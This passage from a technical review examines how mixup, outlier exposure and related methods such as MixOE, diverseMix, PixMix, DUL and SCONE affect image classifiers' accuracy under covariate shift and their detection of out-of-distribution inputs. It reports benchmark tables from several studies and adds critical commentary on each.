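| RegMixup | 9.90 | 16.95 | 22.67 | 32.64 |
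| Recovered outputs, one-hot labels | 15.46 | 23.00 | 17.83 | 31.07 |
| Distance-adjusted mixup | 6.87 | 9.90 | 19.88 | 28.56 |
| Distance-adjusted RegMixup | 5.88 | 6.89 | 18.44 | 26.23 |

Adjusting for distance more than halved input mixup's error on CIFAR-10-C and nearly halved it on CIFAR-100-C. The adjustment also appears to avoid the problem with recalibration. After temperature scaling, ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images was 1.1% with the adjustment, 1.8% with ERM and 2.6% with input mixup. On ImageNet-R, however, the adjustment did slightly worse than ordinary mixup with the ResNet-50 and only slightly better with the transformer. The remedy that recovers unmixed outputs did worse than ordinary mixup on both corrupted CIFAR sets, so its better calibration on clean images did not carry over to corrupted ones.

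### Detecting the shift itself

A user might also want a warning that the inputs have changed, even if they still belong to known classes. Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang (2022), in *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity*, distinguish this task from outlier detection. A covariate shift detector should flag a sketch of a horse if the classifier has trained only on photographs, whereas an outlier detector should flag only images of unknown classes. Good calibration doesn't provide this warning either, because a network that recognises the sketch reliably should have high confidence in its prediction.

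Their detector mixes images at test time and requires no change to training:

1. Classify the test image and note the predicted class.
2. Blend the image with each of 16 random training images, giving the training image a weight of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and then 20%.
3. At each weight, average the probability of the originally predicted class over the 16 blends.
4. Plot these averages against the weight and compute the area under the curve. A small area suggests an unfamiliar domain.

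The detector is based on the idea that predictions on familiar inputs should withstand a little blending better than predictions on shifted ones. The team compared it with the network's highest class probability, which is the simplest confidence score, and with newer outlier detectors. Each image classifier trained on a single domain and had to distinguish that domain from the others. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

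| Dataset | Highest probability | Best newer outlier detector | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 62.6 | 60.4 | 64.2 |
| PACS | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Coloured MNIST | 59.4 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| Text reviews | 69.4 | 68.9 | 75.4 |

The interpolation detector had the best average on all four datasets, but it led by at most 1.6 points on images. On text, where it swaps words or word fragments between reviews instead of blending pixels, its lead was larger but uneven. AUROC rose from 79.7% to 92.1% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and fell from 67.2% to 62.2% on IMDB reviews.

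These detectors would miss most shifted images in practice. On PACS, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs, the interpolation detector caught 14% of images from the other domains, and the highest probability caught 10%. Both did worst on cartoons, with AUROCs of 42.8% and 41.6% respectively. These scores are below chance because the network tended to be more confident on cartoons than on the kind of photographs it had trained on.

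## How is outlier exposure combined with mixup, and what does it add?

Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about inputs outside its classes by showing it examples, such as random photographs from the web. It greatly improves the detection of very unfamiliar inputs but can do little for outliers that resemble the known classes. Mixing training images with outliers improves the detection of these closer outliers, although the network still misses many. The experiments on this combination measure the detection of semantic outliers, not accuracy under covariate shift.

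### Outlier exposure on its own

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the method. For a classifier with K classes, it minimises

E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + β E[ℓ(f(x′), u)].

The first average runs over training examples and the second over outliers x′. The target u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, and β is the weight of the outlier term. With ten classes, the outlier loss is 4.15 when the network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The loss reaches its minimum of 2.30 when every class gets 0.1.

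The team took trained image classifiers and fine-tuned most of them for ten epochs with β = 0.5. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, from which the team removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. The test outliers came from other sources, including textures, scenes and artificial noise. The table gives AUROC in per cent, using the network's highest class probability as its confidence.

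| Training data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| SST (film reviews) | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. The house-number network became better at detecting emojis and photographed letters after training with natural photographs as outliers.

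The variety and realism of the outliers mattered more. A CIFAR-100 network gained almost nothing from exposure to CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Noisy copies of training images also failed as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generative network helped a little, raising AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning that network with real outliers raised AUROC to 97.2%.

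A few outliers can be enough for an easy task. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to distinguish one class of photographs from everything else. On an ImageNet version of this task, training with only 256 random outliers beat the best earlier methods. But random photographs did little to help the classifiers detect subtle anomalies, such as defects in manufactured parts.

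### Three ways to add mixing

Researchers have combined outlier exposure with mixup in three main ways:

- They add the ordinary mixup loss to the outlier loss.
- They mix outliers with each other, and teach the network to treat the results as outliers too.
- They mix training examples with outliers, and teach the network to become less confident as the outlier's share grows.

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) takes the last approach. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, designed it for outliers that look much like the known classes, such as a new species shown to a bird classifier. Each training step works as follows:

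1. Take a training example (x, y) and an outlier x′, and draw a mixing weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
2. Mix the two images, either by averaging their pixels, x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′, or by pasting a patch of one into the other, as in CutMix.
3. Mix the true label with the uniform distribution: ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)u.
4. Minimise ℓ(f(x), y) + β ℓ(f(x̃), ỹ).

The target probability of the true class is λ + (1 − λ)/K. With λ = 0.6 and ten classes, the true class gets 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 and each of the other nine gets 0.04. The true class's target falls steadily from 1 for a pure training image to 0.1 for a pure outlier. If λ is always 0, the method reduces to outlier exposure.

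Ordinary mixup cannot train a network to be this uncertain, because a mix of two training images always has a target of at least 0.5 for one of their classes, however little it resembles either image.

### How the team tested MixOE

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues used four fine-grained datasets, whose classes differ only in detail: aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. They trained on 90 to 200 classes from each dataset and held out the rest as near outliers. For cars, they trained on 150 classes and held out 46. They used images from the other three datasets as distant outliers, so a bird classifier also had to reject aircraft, cars and butterflies. They repeated this with three random splits of the classes in each dataset.

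The training outliers came from WebVision, a set of images from web searches for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. To keep the test fair, the team removed about 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds. They also tuned each method on spare web images instead of the test outliers. However, every network was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes all four subjects. This doesn't favour one method over another, but networks without this pretraining might detect fewer outliers.

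The table gives the change in TNR95, in percentage points, compared with thresholding the confidence of an ordinary network. Each figure is an average over the three splits.

| Training | Outliers | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Distant | +27.6 | +12.5 | +4.9 | +29.3 |
| Outlier exposure | Near | −1.3 | −3.6 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| MixOE, averaged pixels | Distant | +20.0 | +12.2 | +6.4 | +17.6 |
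| MixOE, averaged pixels | Near | +6.1 | +6.9 | +5.7 | +4.3 |
| MixOE, cut and paste | Distant | +28.0 | +12.5 | +5.4 | +23.2 |
| MixOE, cut and paste | Near | +8.0 | +12.8 | +7.4 | +4.3 |

Outlier exposure gained 4.9 to 29.3 points on distant outliers but lost 1.0 to 3.6 points on near ones. MixOE with cut-and-paste mixing gained 4.3 to 12.8 points on near outliers. On distant outliers it roughly matched outlier exposure, except for birds, where it gained 6 points less than outlier exposure did.

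Near outliers remained hard to detect. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known birds, cut-and-paste MixOE detected only about 27% of birds from unknown species, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. It did best on cars, where it detected 69% of unknown models, up from 56%.

The results also varied somewhat between splits. On near aircraft outliers, MixOE with averaged pixels gained 11.5 and 8.7 points on two splits but lost 2.0 on the third. Each split had only about 330 such images, so 2 points is about seven images.

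MixOE did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. With cut-and-paste mixing, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points across the four datasets, while outlier exposure alone lowered it by 0.3. The team suggest that mixes made mostly from a training image act as extra training data, which would help when a class has only tens of images.

### How much do the outliers contribute?

The team also mixed training images only with each other, keeping the loss on unmixed images as RegMixup does. The table shows the resulting changes in TNR95.

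| Mixing without outliers | Outliers | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged pixels | Distant | +8.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 | +2.3 |
| Averaged pixels | Near | +3.5 | +3.0 | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Cut and paste | Distant | −4.1 | −12.2 | −2.9 | −4.4 |
| Cut and paste | Near | +3.5 | +9.1 | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Mixing alone achieved between a third and 70% of MixOE's gain on near outliers. The training outliers supplied the rest, along with nearly all of the gain on distant outliers. This fits the difference in targets, because only MixOE trains the network to spread its confidence over every class.

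To explain MixOE's advantage, the team projected an ordinary network's features onto two dimensions. The web images surrounded the distant outliers but missed much of the area occupied by near outliers. Mixes of training and web images covered more of that area. This broader coverage is a plausible explanation, but the projection compresses 2,048 dimensions into two, so points that look close together may be far apart in the original feature space.

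Confidence is also used to detect misclassified examples from known classes. The 2024 review *Open-world machine learning* reports that outlier exposure often makes these mistakes harder to detect. This matters under covariate shift, which makes them more common. OpenMix, another method that mixes training examples with outliers, aims to detect both mistakes and outliers.

### Why adding the two losses failed

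A simpler design mixes training images with each other and separately applies outlier exposure to unmixed outliers. When Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by up to 10%. Detection was also sometimes worse than with an ordinary network, with TNR95 falling by up to 10% on distant outliers and up to 20% on near ones.

They attribute the failure to conflicting targets. Some mixes of two training images fall in the same region of the network's feature space as the web images. With 100 classes, an even mix of two classes has a target of 0.5 for each, while a web image has a target of 0.01 for every class. If the network can't distinguish the two kinds of input and is trained on them equally often, its best prediction is the average of the two targets. That average gives 0.255 to each of the two mixed classes and 0.005 to each of the others, which matches neither target. The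 conflict resembles manifold intrusion.

MixOE reduces this conflict because its targets approach the uniform distribution as a mixed sample approaches an outlier. But the evidence for the explanation is again a two-dimensional projection, and the team reports only the largest losses for the combined version. The failure is still informative, because neither component alone did comparable damage to near-outlier detection.

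### Mixing outliers with each other

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues tested an early version of this idea in *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020). They gave the network an extra class for outliers, mixed outliers with each other and with random noise, and mixed training images only within the same class. The training outliers for their CIFAR networks came from SVHN and Tiny ImageNet.

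Detection was almost perfect on those two datasets, with an AUROC of 99.9%. On LSUN, a set of scene photographs absent from training, AUROC was 92.0% for the CIFAR-10 network and 71.6% for the CIFAR-100 network, so the high scores show mainly that the networks learned to recognise those particular outlier datasets. Adding noise to the mixes did help with unfamiliar outliers, raising AUROC on LSUN from 89% to 92% for CIFAR-10 and from 66% to 72% for CIFAR-100.

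Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, proposed diverseMix, which chooses the mixing weight according to what the network has yet to learn. For two outliers i and j, let sᵢ and sⱼ be the scores that measure how familiar each looks to the network. The method computes

ŝᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(sᵢ/T) + exp(sⱼ/T)),

and likewise ŝⱼ, where T is a constant. It then draws λ, the share of outlier i, from a Beta(ŝᵢα, ŝⱼα) distribution. On average, λ equals ŝᵢ. If outlier i's score is higher by exactly T, it makes up about 73% of the mix on average. Training therefore concentrates on outliers that the network still mistakes for familiar images.

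The team prove that using a wider range of outliers cannot raise an upper bound on the detector's error, and argue that mixing widens the range. But reducing this bound does not guarantee that the actual error falls. The argument also assumes that mixed outliers remain outliers. If a blend of two outliers resembled a known class, as a blended "1" and "5" can resemble an "8", training would make the network less confident in predicting that class.

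The table gives TNR95 in per cent. For CIFAR, the training outliers were small ImageNet pictures. ImageNet-200 uses 200 ImageNet classes for training and the other 800 as outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.0 | 19.7 | 29.7 | 45.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.3 | 80.5 | 40.9 | 45.1 |
| MixOE | 85.5 | 72.3 | 31.6 | 49.5 |
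| diverseMix | 98.1 | 91.5 | 40.2 | 51.4 |

diverseMix clearly did best on CIFAR, but part of its lead over outlier exposure comes from a different loss and confidence score. When the team kept these fixed and changed only the mixing, TNR95 on CIFAR-100 was 83.7% without mixing, 87.4% with ordinary mixup of outliers and 91.5% with diverseMix. CutMix added almost nothing.

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure helped with near outliers and MixOE mainly with distant ones, the reverse of the results on fine-grained datasets. The training outliers may explain this. On ImageNet-200 they came from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which probably include many things similar to the 200 known ones, so outlier exposure could train on examples close to the known classes. For the fine-grained datasets, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues had deliberately removed such examples. MixOE's advantage on near outliers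 may therefore depend on having no real training outliers that resemble the known classes.

### Mixing at the network's output

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved MixOE's averaging from the pixels to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Write z(x) for the logits of image x. Their method computes

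z̃ = λz(x) + (1 − λ)z(x′)

and trains the resulting probabilities towards the same target as MixOE. An optional consistency loss, ‖z̃ − z(x̃)‖, penalises any difference between the mixed logits and the logits of the mixed image.

Mixing logits did not help by itself. With α = 1, it gave an AUROC of 97.6% on the bird dataset, compared with 99.3% for MixOE. With the consistency loss, both versions reached 99.8%, so the loss seems to matter more than where the mixing happens. But the loss also lowered MixOE's accuracy on known birds from 84.9% to 79.6%. Shinohara and colleagues found that it pushes the logits of outliers towards zero but can also blur the differences between known classes.

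These scores are useful only for comparing methods within the study. The paper describes its test outliers as held-out classes, but AUROC on held-out birds was only about 80% in the original MixOE experiments. A difference this large suggests that the two studies did not test equally difficult outliers.

### Making outliers from hidden representations

Other methods make their own outliers instead of collecting them, and some of these still mix pixels. *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (2023) describes one called Multiple Input Mixup. Its average AUROC was 97.0% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.2% and 71.8% for outlier exposure. The large lead on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect a weak baseline, since outlier exposure averaged 87.9% in its original study, though that study used a different selection of outliers.

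Outliers can also come from hidden representations. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and draws artificial outliers from its least likely regions. A later method, RONF, mixes these artificial outliers with each other. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) instead swaps some entries between features from two types of data. The swap breaks the usual correlations, so the result is unlikely under the training distribution, but it may not resemble the outliers a network will meet in use.

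The closest relative of manifold mixup among these methods is ARES, which Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ARES*. It works in four stages:

1. Alter each training image by blending it with a fractal, a computer-generated pattern with detail at every scale. The label stays the same.
2. Average the features of pairs of altered images at the last hidden layer, as in manifold mixup, with α = 2.
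3. Fit one Gaussian distribution to all the mixed features, and draw artificial outliers from its least likely regions.
4. Train the network to classify the altered images and to give them different energy scores from the artificial outliers. The energy score is a measure of familiarity computed from the logits.

ARES uses the mixed features only to decide where artificial outliers should lie, and does not give them mixed labels as manifold mixup does. It needs no photographs of outliers, so it is more an alternative to outlier exposure than an extension of it.

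The table gives TNR95 in per cent, averaged over five sets of test outliers. Dream-OOD is another method that creates artificial outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.3 | 16.2 |
| MixOE | 67.8 | 36.8 |
| VOS | 67.7 | 28.4 |
| RONF | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| Dream-OOD | 91.0 | 57.6 |
| ARES | 91.4 | 61.9 |

ARES had the best averages, but Jung and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs and most of the other methods for about 100. When trained for 100 epochs, it scored 86.5% on CIFAR-10, well above MixOE but below Dream-OOD. Jung and colleagues could not reproduce RONF, so they used the figures from its own paper. MixOE's 67.8% is far below the 85.5% that Yao, Han and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with a different network and partly different test outliers, so its score depends heavily on the set-up.

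Mixing features contributed little to this result. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and LSUN scenes as outliers, the full method had a TNR95 of 94.0%, compared with 93.0% without feature mixing and 88.8% without the fractals. The full method's score on this test ranges from 93.9% to 95.2% across the paper's experiments, so the one-point gain from mixing features could be chance. The fractals made a larger difference, and they add patterns that no mixture of training images contains.

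## Does training on outliers help or harm accuracy on shifted inputs?

Training on outliers rarely helps a network classify shifted inputs, and in several experiments it lowered accuracy by ten percentage points or more. The size of the drop depends heavily on the choice of outliers and their weight in training. Some newer methods avoid most of the drop.

### Accepting shifted inputs while rejecting outliers

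Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on images outside its classes. This may also lower its confidence on an image of a car in thick fog, which it should still label as a car.

Suppose a network receives 100 foggy photographs of classes it was trained on and 100 photographs of things outside those classes. The class it rates most probable is correct for 74 of the foggy photographs. It gives that class as its answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the image.

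| Threshold | Foggy, answered correctly | Foggy, answered wrongly | Foggy, rejected | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 25 |

Raising the threshold catches 35 more outliers and prevents 15 wrong answers, but loses 20 correct ones. Outlier exposure would improve this trade-off if it lowered confidence only on the outliers. If it also lowers confidence on the foggy images, the network rejects more of them. Outlier exposure can also change which class is most probable for a foggy image, leaving fewer than 74 correct predictions. Changing the threshold cannot recover that loss.

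Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a shifted image of a known class, such as a car in fog. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the convention that these images count as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift, because it can make predictions unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests its detector on both covariate and semantic shift. A high detection rate on shifted images therefore counts as good performance only in papers that want those images flagged.

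### The OpenOOD benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 detection methods under the same conditions. For the CIFAR networks, the training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes that do not overlap with the test outliers. The table gives results in per cent for an 18-layer ResNet, averaged over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC on near outliers | CIFAR-10, AUROC on distant outliers | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUROC on near outliers | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
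|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.03 | 90.73 | 95.06 | 80.27 | 77.25 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | 96.00 | 94.63 | 88.30 | 76.84 |
| MixOE | 88.73 | 91.93 | 94.55 | 80.95 | 75.13 |

Outlier exposure ranked first on near outliers for both datasets. MixOE barely beat ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 it trailed several methods that use no outliers. The team attributes outlier exposure's lead on CIFAR-100 to its training outliers' resemblance to one of the near test sets. This fits earlier evidence that MixOE does best when no outliers resembling the test set are available for training. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure raised AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% on near outliers but lowered it from 90.1% to 89.0% on distant ones.

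The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" setting, in which the detector must accept shifted images of known classes from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. The outliers stay the same. With the full 1,000 ImageNet classes, most methods' AUROC on near outliers was more than 10 points lower than in the standard setting. For the method that uses the highest class probability as its score, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

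The shifted images make up 50,000 of the 95,000 images that the detector should accept, so this drop implies an AUROC of about 47% for the shifted images alone. The network was slightly more confident about unknown objects than about shifted images of known ones. By the same arithmetic, it classified only about 35% of the shifted images correctly. It would therefore have misclassified many of the rejected images, and a user might well prefer to have those rejected.

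The published full-spectrum results cover detectors added to a trained network, training methods that use no outliers, and six data augmentation methods. They omit outlier exposure and MixOE because suitable training outliers are hard to find for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. RegMixup raised AUROC on near outliers only from 60.8% to 61.3%, while AugMix reached 63.1%.

Detectors that do not change the network's weights seem less likely to reduce accuracy. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested several detectors that adjust a trained network's internal activations, and on average they left accuracy on CIFAR-10-C unchanged.

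### How much accuracy outlier exposure costs

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers with the outlier exposure loss and tested them on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the results in per cent. DUL is the team's method.

| Known classes | Training outliers | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | TNR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
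| CIFAR-10 | None | Ordinary | 96.11 | 87.35 | 58.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet | Outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 93.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 597 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 95.94 | 80.51 | 88.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet | DUL | 96.02 | 88.01 | 94.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | Ordinary | 80.99 | 55.95 | 25.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet | Outlier exposure | 80.21 | 45.48 | 77.71 |
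| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet | DUL | 81.30 | 56.27 | 87.51 |
| ImageNet-200 | None | Ordinary | 85.15 | 74.84 | 41.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | Other 800 classes | Outlier exposure | 84.92 | 74.75 | 46.38 |
| ImageNet-200 | Other 800 classes | DUL | 85.65 | 75.59 | 50.86 |

On the CIFAR datasets, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by 7 to 15 points on noisy images but by less than one point on clean ones, so testing only on clean images would miss the problem. On ImageNet-200 the drop almost disappeared, but detection also improved much less.

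Average error across the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C rose from 23.6% to 32.4% with the shrunken ImageNet pictures and to 30.0% with the 597 classes. The increase varied widely by type of corruption, and the table shows the error for four of them.

| Corruption | No outliers | Shrunken ImageNet | 597 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 9.61 | 11.43 | 10.56 |
| Low contrast | 18.19 | 16.99 | 16.38 |
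| Glass blur | 42.35 | 81.99 | 51.96 |
| JPEG compression | 18.61 | 21.37 | 41.25 |

Fog did little extra harm, while JPEG compression was a serious problem with only one of the two outlier sets. The networks may have learned to recognise each set partly by fine texture or traces of compression, and then treated corrupted images with similar traces as outliers. The team did not test this explanation.

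In other experiments, the size of the accuracy loss varied. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the same 597 classes as outliers, and accuracy fell by over 10% on their shifted test sets. But Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, found almost no loss. Outlier exposure reduced error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.4% to 25.1%, and raised error on CIFAR-100-C from 50.0% to somewhere between 50.3% and 51.5% (the paper gives both figures). The studies used different networks and training procedures, and probably different outliers, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

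The weight on the outlier loss also matters, as a small weight can achieve most of the detection gain of a larger one with less than half the increase in error. In a separate experiment on noisy CIFAR-10, Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a weight of 0.0005 raised TNR95 from 64.9% to 91.6%, while error rose from 9.6% to 13.6%. Increasing the weight to 0.5 added less than 3 points of TNR95 but raised error to 18.5%.

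### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss on shifted inputs. For K classes it has roughly the form

loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √(2(L − log K)) − 2d,

where L is the outlier exposure loss on the test outliers and C is a constant. The quantity d is the most by which two networks' disagreement on shifted inputs can exceed their disagreement on outliers. As outlier exposure succeeds, L falls towards its minimum of log K, the square root shrinks and the bound rises.

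A rise in the lower bound does not prove that the actual loss rises. The bound is also weak if d is large, as it could be for flexible networks that can treat shifted images and outliers differently. The team argue that d is limited in practice because some outliers closely resemble shifted images of known classes.

DUL avoids the conflict by using two kinds of uncertainty. The network's outputs define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give the first class a probability of 90%, but the uncertainty about that figure is much greater with (9, 1). On outliers, DUL increases this uncertainty and penalises changes to the probabilities themselves. The detector then uses this uncertainty instead of the network's confidence.

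DUL detected outliers about as well as outlier exposure or better, without losing accuracy on noisy images. It did not generally improve accuracy, and its average error on CIFAR-10-C was 23.7%, against 23.6% for ordinary training. Adding the same penalty to outlier exposure restored accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 to 87.4%, but outlier detection (TNR95) fell from 93.4% to 70.4%. Outlier exposure has to change the class probabilities to detect outliers, so detection conflicts directly with preserving accuracy.

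### Learning from unlabelled data with both kinds of shift

A deployed system collects ordinary inputs, shifted inputs and outliers without labels to tell them apart. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) proposes SCONE, a method that trains on such a mixture. In the paper's main experiment, 40% of the unlabelled images were ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% were CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and 10% were outliers.

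SCONE extends an earlier method, WOODS. Both use the energy score

E(x) = −log Σ exp(fⱼ(x)),

where fⱼ(x) is the network's raw score for class j, and they reject inputs with an energy above zero. WOODS pushes the energy of the unlabelled images above zero while keeping that of most labelled images below zero. This also pushes up the noisy images, because nothing marks them as members of known classes. SCONE instead requires the labelled images to have an energy below a negative margin η. Noisy images resemble the labelled ones, so their energy tends to fall too, and the score for their correct class rises.

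A simple proof supports this idea for two classes. Suppose the raw scores are g/2 and −g/2, so that the sign of g decides the class. An energy below η then implies that |g| is greater than 2(−η − log 2). If every shifted input lies within a distance δ of a correctly classified training input in feature space, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance, no prediction can flip as long as

η < −log 2 − Lδ/2.

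Under the same condition, the detector also accepts every shifted input. But with these raw scores, the energy can never exceed −log 2, so the detector would accept every outlier too.

The table gives results in per cent with house numbers as the outliers.

| Training | Accuracy with noise | Clean accuracy | TNR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.05 | 94.84 | 64.41 |
| Mixup | 79.17 | 93.30 | 2.67 |
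| Outlier exposure on the mixture | 37.61 | 94.68 | 99.16 |
| WOODS | 52.76 | 94.86 | 97.89 |
| SCONE (η = −10) | 84.69 | 94.65 | 89.14 |

Mixup improved accuracy on noisy images, but networks trained with it almost entirely failed to detect house numbers as out-of-distribution. The energy score may exaggerate this failure, since Pinto and colleagues found that a score based on raw outputs worked poorly with mixup.

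Outlier exposure usually harms accuracy less than its score of 37.6% suggests, because half of its supposed outliers were noisy pictures of known classes. Such contamination also lowered WOODS's accuracy on noisy images, from 76.4% when the mixture contained no noisy images to 73.7% when they made up 10% and 52.8% when they made up half. Anyone who collects outliers from a system in use should therefore check them for shifted examples of known classes.

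SCONE improved accuracy but detected fewer outliers than WOODS. It also trained on the same kinds of noise and outliers that appeared in the test. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran SCONE on CIFAR-10 without shifted images in the training mixture, its accuracy on noisy images was about 79%, well below the 87% from ordinary training.

### PixMix: adding patterns but keeping the label

Like MixOE, PixMix mixes training images with outliers, pictures that belong to no class. With ten classes, MixOE gives an even blend of a cat and an outlier a target of 0.55 for "cat". PixMix keeps the target at 1, so the network learns to ignore the outlier instead of becoming less confident.

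For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Apply a random standard edit, such as a rotation, half of the time.
2. Choose a random number of mixing rounds, from zero to four.
3. In each round, add or multiply in either another edited copy of the image or a picture from a separate collection.
4. Train the network to predict the original label.

The collection contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are computer-generated images that strongly activate particular neurons. The table gives results in per cent for a 40-layer wide ResNet. Calibration error is measured on corrupted images. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more.

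| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C calibration error | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100-C error | CIFAR-100-C calibration error | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4 | 22.7 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Mixup | 21.0 | 12.1 | 88.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 12.4 | 9.4 | 89.2 | 35.4 | 18.8 | 84.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 25.1 | 13.0 | 98.4 | 50.3–51.5 | 15.2 | 90.3 |
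| PixMix | 9.5 | 3.7 | 97.0 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

PixMix had the lowest error and the best calibration on both datasets, and it nearly matched outlier exposure at detecting outliers. On ImageNet, it also improved error, calibration and outlier detection, reducing mean corruption error from 78.2 to 65.8 and raising AUROC from 79.7% to 85.7%.

The benefit depends on which pictures are mixed in. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues replaced their collection of fractals and feature visualisations with random web photographs, error on CIFAR-100-C was 34.5% and AUROC was 86.2%. Mixing each image only with edited copies of itself gave 34.1% and 86.5%. Compared with that baseline, the web photographs improved neither measure, while the fractals and feature visualisations improved both.

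PixMix detects some kinds of outlier much better than others. With a network trained to classify scenes, its AUROC was 100% on all three test sets of artificial images, such as noise and blobs. On ImageNet photographs it was 71.5%, compared with 86.5% for outlier exposure and 63.0% for ordinary training. In OpenOOD's tests on near outliers, PixMix raised AUROC by less than one point for the full ImageNet and lowered it by about one point for ImageNet-200.

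### Mixup and outlier exposure together

No published study appears to combine mixup or manifold mixup with outlier exposure and report accuracy under covariate shift. Li and colleagues measured outlier exposure's effect on accuracy but did not combine it with mixup. Shinohara and colleagues combined mixing with outlier exposure, but they did so to improve outlier detection in fine-grained tasks.

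MixOE could reduce accuracy less than outlier exposure does. Its target gives the true class the highest probability as long as any of the training image remains in the mix, so a network that treats a foggy car as part car and part outlier should still predict "car". But the network would be less confident, and a detector might then reject the image. To measure both effects, researchers would need to run ordinary training, mixup, outlier exposure and MixOE on the same network, then report accuracy on shifted images before and after rejection.
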